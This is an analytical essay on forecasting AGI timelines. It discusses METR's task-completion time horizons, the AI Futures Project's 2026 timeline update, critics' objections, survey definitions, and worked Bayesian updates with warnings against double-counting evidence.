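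The weakness of forecasting AGI from computing power is that nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. This matters less while computing power is growing fast. If the effective amount rises tenfold a year, a requirement 1,000 times higher delays AGI by only three years. Once growth slows, the same increase could delay it by decades.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

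1. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human completion time.
4. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A 12-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours, not that the system works for 12 hours.

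In January, METR (2026) found that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. That month Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released only two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra's forecast already seemed much too conservative.

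The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but this uncertainty has little effect on forecast dates. Consider when AI will handle software tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from the estimate of 12 hours, reaching that length takes log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, counting from February 2026, AI gets there in September 2028. Starting from 66 hours gives November 2027, and starting from 5.3 hours gives March 2029.

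The doubling time matters more, and it seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human completion times were estimated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would move the date above by only about five months.

It is less clear that the trend will continue. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore needn't mean a steady increase in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues more generally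 that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends partly on what people choose to plot.

The tasks were also mostly in software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for using the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which is a much broader claim. METR has tried to fix this with an update that covers longer and more open-ended work, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that AI was weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations,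 its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other tests show the same pattern. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

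### The AI Futures Project's November update

The most influential recent forecast is from the team behind *AI 2027*, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers two milestones. The first, a *superhuman AI researcher*, is roughly AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, *top-expert-dominating AI*, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the authors now expect the first milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

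Their main reason was the assessment of Anthropic by METR, from which they derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then dated the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI contributes to research speed for each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
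| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the team's own model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would affect several rows at once.

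A further problem with the last row is that, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that matched the new evidence. That is reasonable if the model is basically right and some of its inputs were off, but if it leaves out something important, the remaining runs may match the evidence for the wrong reason. The authors looked for an explanation of the miss but did not reach a firm conclusion.

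Forecasts had been moving to earlier dates for months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes and thinks people should have made them months earlier. However, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

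### What the critics dispute

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that progress at Anthropic has sped up but disagrees about the cause and the implications. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone could make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, so AI would account for less of the speed-up.

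Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, reasoning that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies labor became only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But these estimates leave out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, and they describe OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

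Tadepalli's more important objection, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that automating AI research may not be enough to make AI good at everything else. METR's assessment didn't test this.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolated to September 2026, the trend implies that the best system should succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes Naam derives from OpenAI's data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes from Google's.

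A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but part of it may come from the 80 percent threshold. Some tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible or badly specified, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible, even a perfect system would succeed on less than 80 percent of them. METR chooses tasks with clear standards of success, so its tests mostly avoid this problem. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI is unreliable in ordinary work than that METR's horizons are 133 times too long.

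### How the definition moves the date

The 2023 survey also asked when all human labor could be automated, and the answers were far later:

| Milestone | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

The two medians from 2023 are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If the respondents had this distinction in mind, they expected machines to take 69 years to spread after becoming able to do every task.

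The survey's wording doesn't support this reading. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, and counted labor as fully automated once machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been nearly the same under these definitions.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and imagined robots replacing nurses and plumbers. Others may have found it easier to think of obstacles when they pictured a whole job. The medians can't show how much each explanation contributes, so 69 years isn't a usable estimate of L. Still, a forecaster can move the "expert date for AGI" by that much by choosing one question instead of the other.

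Forecasts published in 2026 have the same problem on a smaller scale. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to do many other jobs, so its arrival wouldn't necessarily mean AGI as defined here. Top-expert-dominating AI would exceed the definition, which only requires AI to match people in most cognitive work. Mowshowitz points out that people also use "timelines" for the date when AI has some effect in the physical world, or when people can no longer change what happens. Before concluding that two forecasts disagree about AI, a reader should check whether they predict the same event.

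### Working through one update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a historical estimate with direct evidence. The forecaster needs a starting probability, or prior, and a likelihood ratio: here, how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near (within ten years) than if it isn't. Davidson's formula gave a prior of 5.6 percent when k was 100. If the evidence is 10 times likelier when AGI is near, the calculation is:

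1. Convert the prior to odds: 0.056 / 0.944 = 0.059.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio: 0.059 × 10 = 0.59.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.59 / 1.59 = 37 percent.

With a ratio of 30, the odds are 1.78 and the probability is 64 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for the priors that the formula gave with k at 300, 100 and 2:

| Prior for the next ten years | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 100 |
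|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 5% | 21% | 44% | 73% |
| 5.6% | 11% | 37% | 64% | 86% |
| 12.3% | 22% | 58% | 81% | 93% |

With a ratio of 10, the forecast ranges from 21 to 58 percent depending on the prior. With the middle prior, it ranges from 11 to 86 percent depending on the ratio, so the judgment about the evidence now matters more than the prior. When the best AI systems could barely write a coherent paragraph, most people would have put the ratio close to 1, and the forecast would have depended almost entirely on the prior.

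Nobody can look up the ratio. Suppose the evidence is that AI proves famous conjectures and speeds up AI research but does badly at open-ended work. Someone who thinks that skill at research carries over to most other jobs might give a 60 percent chance of seeing this evidence if AGI is near and a 2 percent chance otherwise, for a ratio of 30. Someone who thinks that mathematics and programming are special because computers can check the answers might say 60 and 30 percent, for a ratio of 2. Chess supports some caution, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and AGI did not arrive in the next ten years.

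A surprising result doesn't necessarily have a large ratio. AI's gold at the Mathematical Olympiad should have greatly surprised the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3 percent chance. But if they had thought a gold was almost as unlikely with AGI near as with AGI far away, the result would barely have changed their AGI forecasts.

### Counting the same progress twice

Treating related evidence as independent can easily produce an extreme forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a ratio of 10 each to AI's mathematical proofs, METR's time horizons and the speed-up at Anthropic. Multiplying them gives 1,000, which raises the 5.6 percent prior to 98 percent. But all three partly reflect the same improvement at tasks with checkable answers. Someone who already knows about the proofs should expect long time horizons whether or not AGI is near. If the time horizons then add a ratio of only 1.5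 and the speed-up 1.2, the combined ratio is 18, and the forecast is 52 percent.

Updating on expert forecasts can also count the same evidence twice. Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because of METR's assessment, so a forecaster who updates on both the assessment and their forecast counts the assessment twice. The same problem applies to Metaculus, where participants can read both. The starting estimate can overlap with the evidence as well. Davidson's version based on computing power already assumes that training runs will keep growing, so that growth shouldn't raise the estimate again.

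Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the speed-up at Anthropic that AI will fully automate AI research sooner and, less confidently, that progress will keep accelerating after that. Both can be right, but they rely on different explanations of the same measurement. Progress might have doubled because AI already does much of the work, which would support the first conclusion, or because a moderate amount of help has a large effect, which would support the second. The strongest versions of both explanations together would imply more acceleration than METR measured.

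### Where history deserves more weight, and where less

History deserves considerable weight in forecasts of deployment, because budgets, habits and responsibility for mistakes change slowly even when AI improves quickly. The small rise in AI-assisted work hours since 2024 supports this. A forecaster who expects AGI to do much of its own installation should explicitly shorten the historical delay rather than drop it.

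Regulation also tends to change independently of technical progress. European restrictions held back gas-fired power stations for 15 years, and a better turbine wouldn't have changed the law. But past delays vary so much that they support a wide range of estimates better than a single typical delay, and governments may treat AGI differently from cotton or gas. A possible deliberate slowdown matters even to people who accept every technical argument for an early date. If someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it, their overall forecast should be 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent.

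There is also a fairly strong case for using history to forecast economic effects, although electricity and computers are a very small sample. Individual factories often gained quickly from electricity, so history is a better guide to when national productivity will rise than to when the first companies will benefit.

When people can measure a capability directly, they should give history much less weight. Giving AI a theorem to prove or a program to fix is a better test of whether it can do so than looking at how long people took to adopt cars. Even recent history can be out of date. Cotra started from a trend in time horizons that went back to 2019, adjusted it upward, and still had to reconsider within two months.

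AI companies can most easily train the abilities that are easiest to measure. For work with no clear standard of success, a high score on a related test is therefore weaker evidence, and past cases become more useful. The most relevant cases show how long earlier systems took to go from a good demonstration to dependable work. Self-driving cars took most of two decades, so an AI that handles one legal dispute well in 2026 could still be years from handling most such disputes well.
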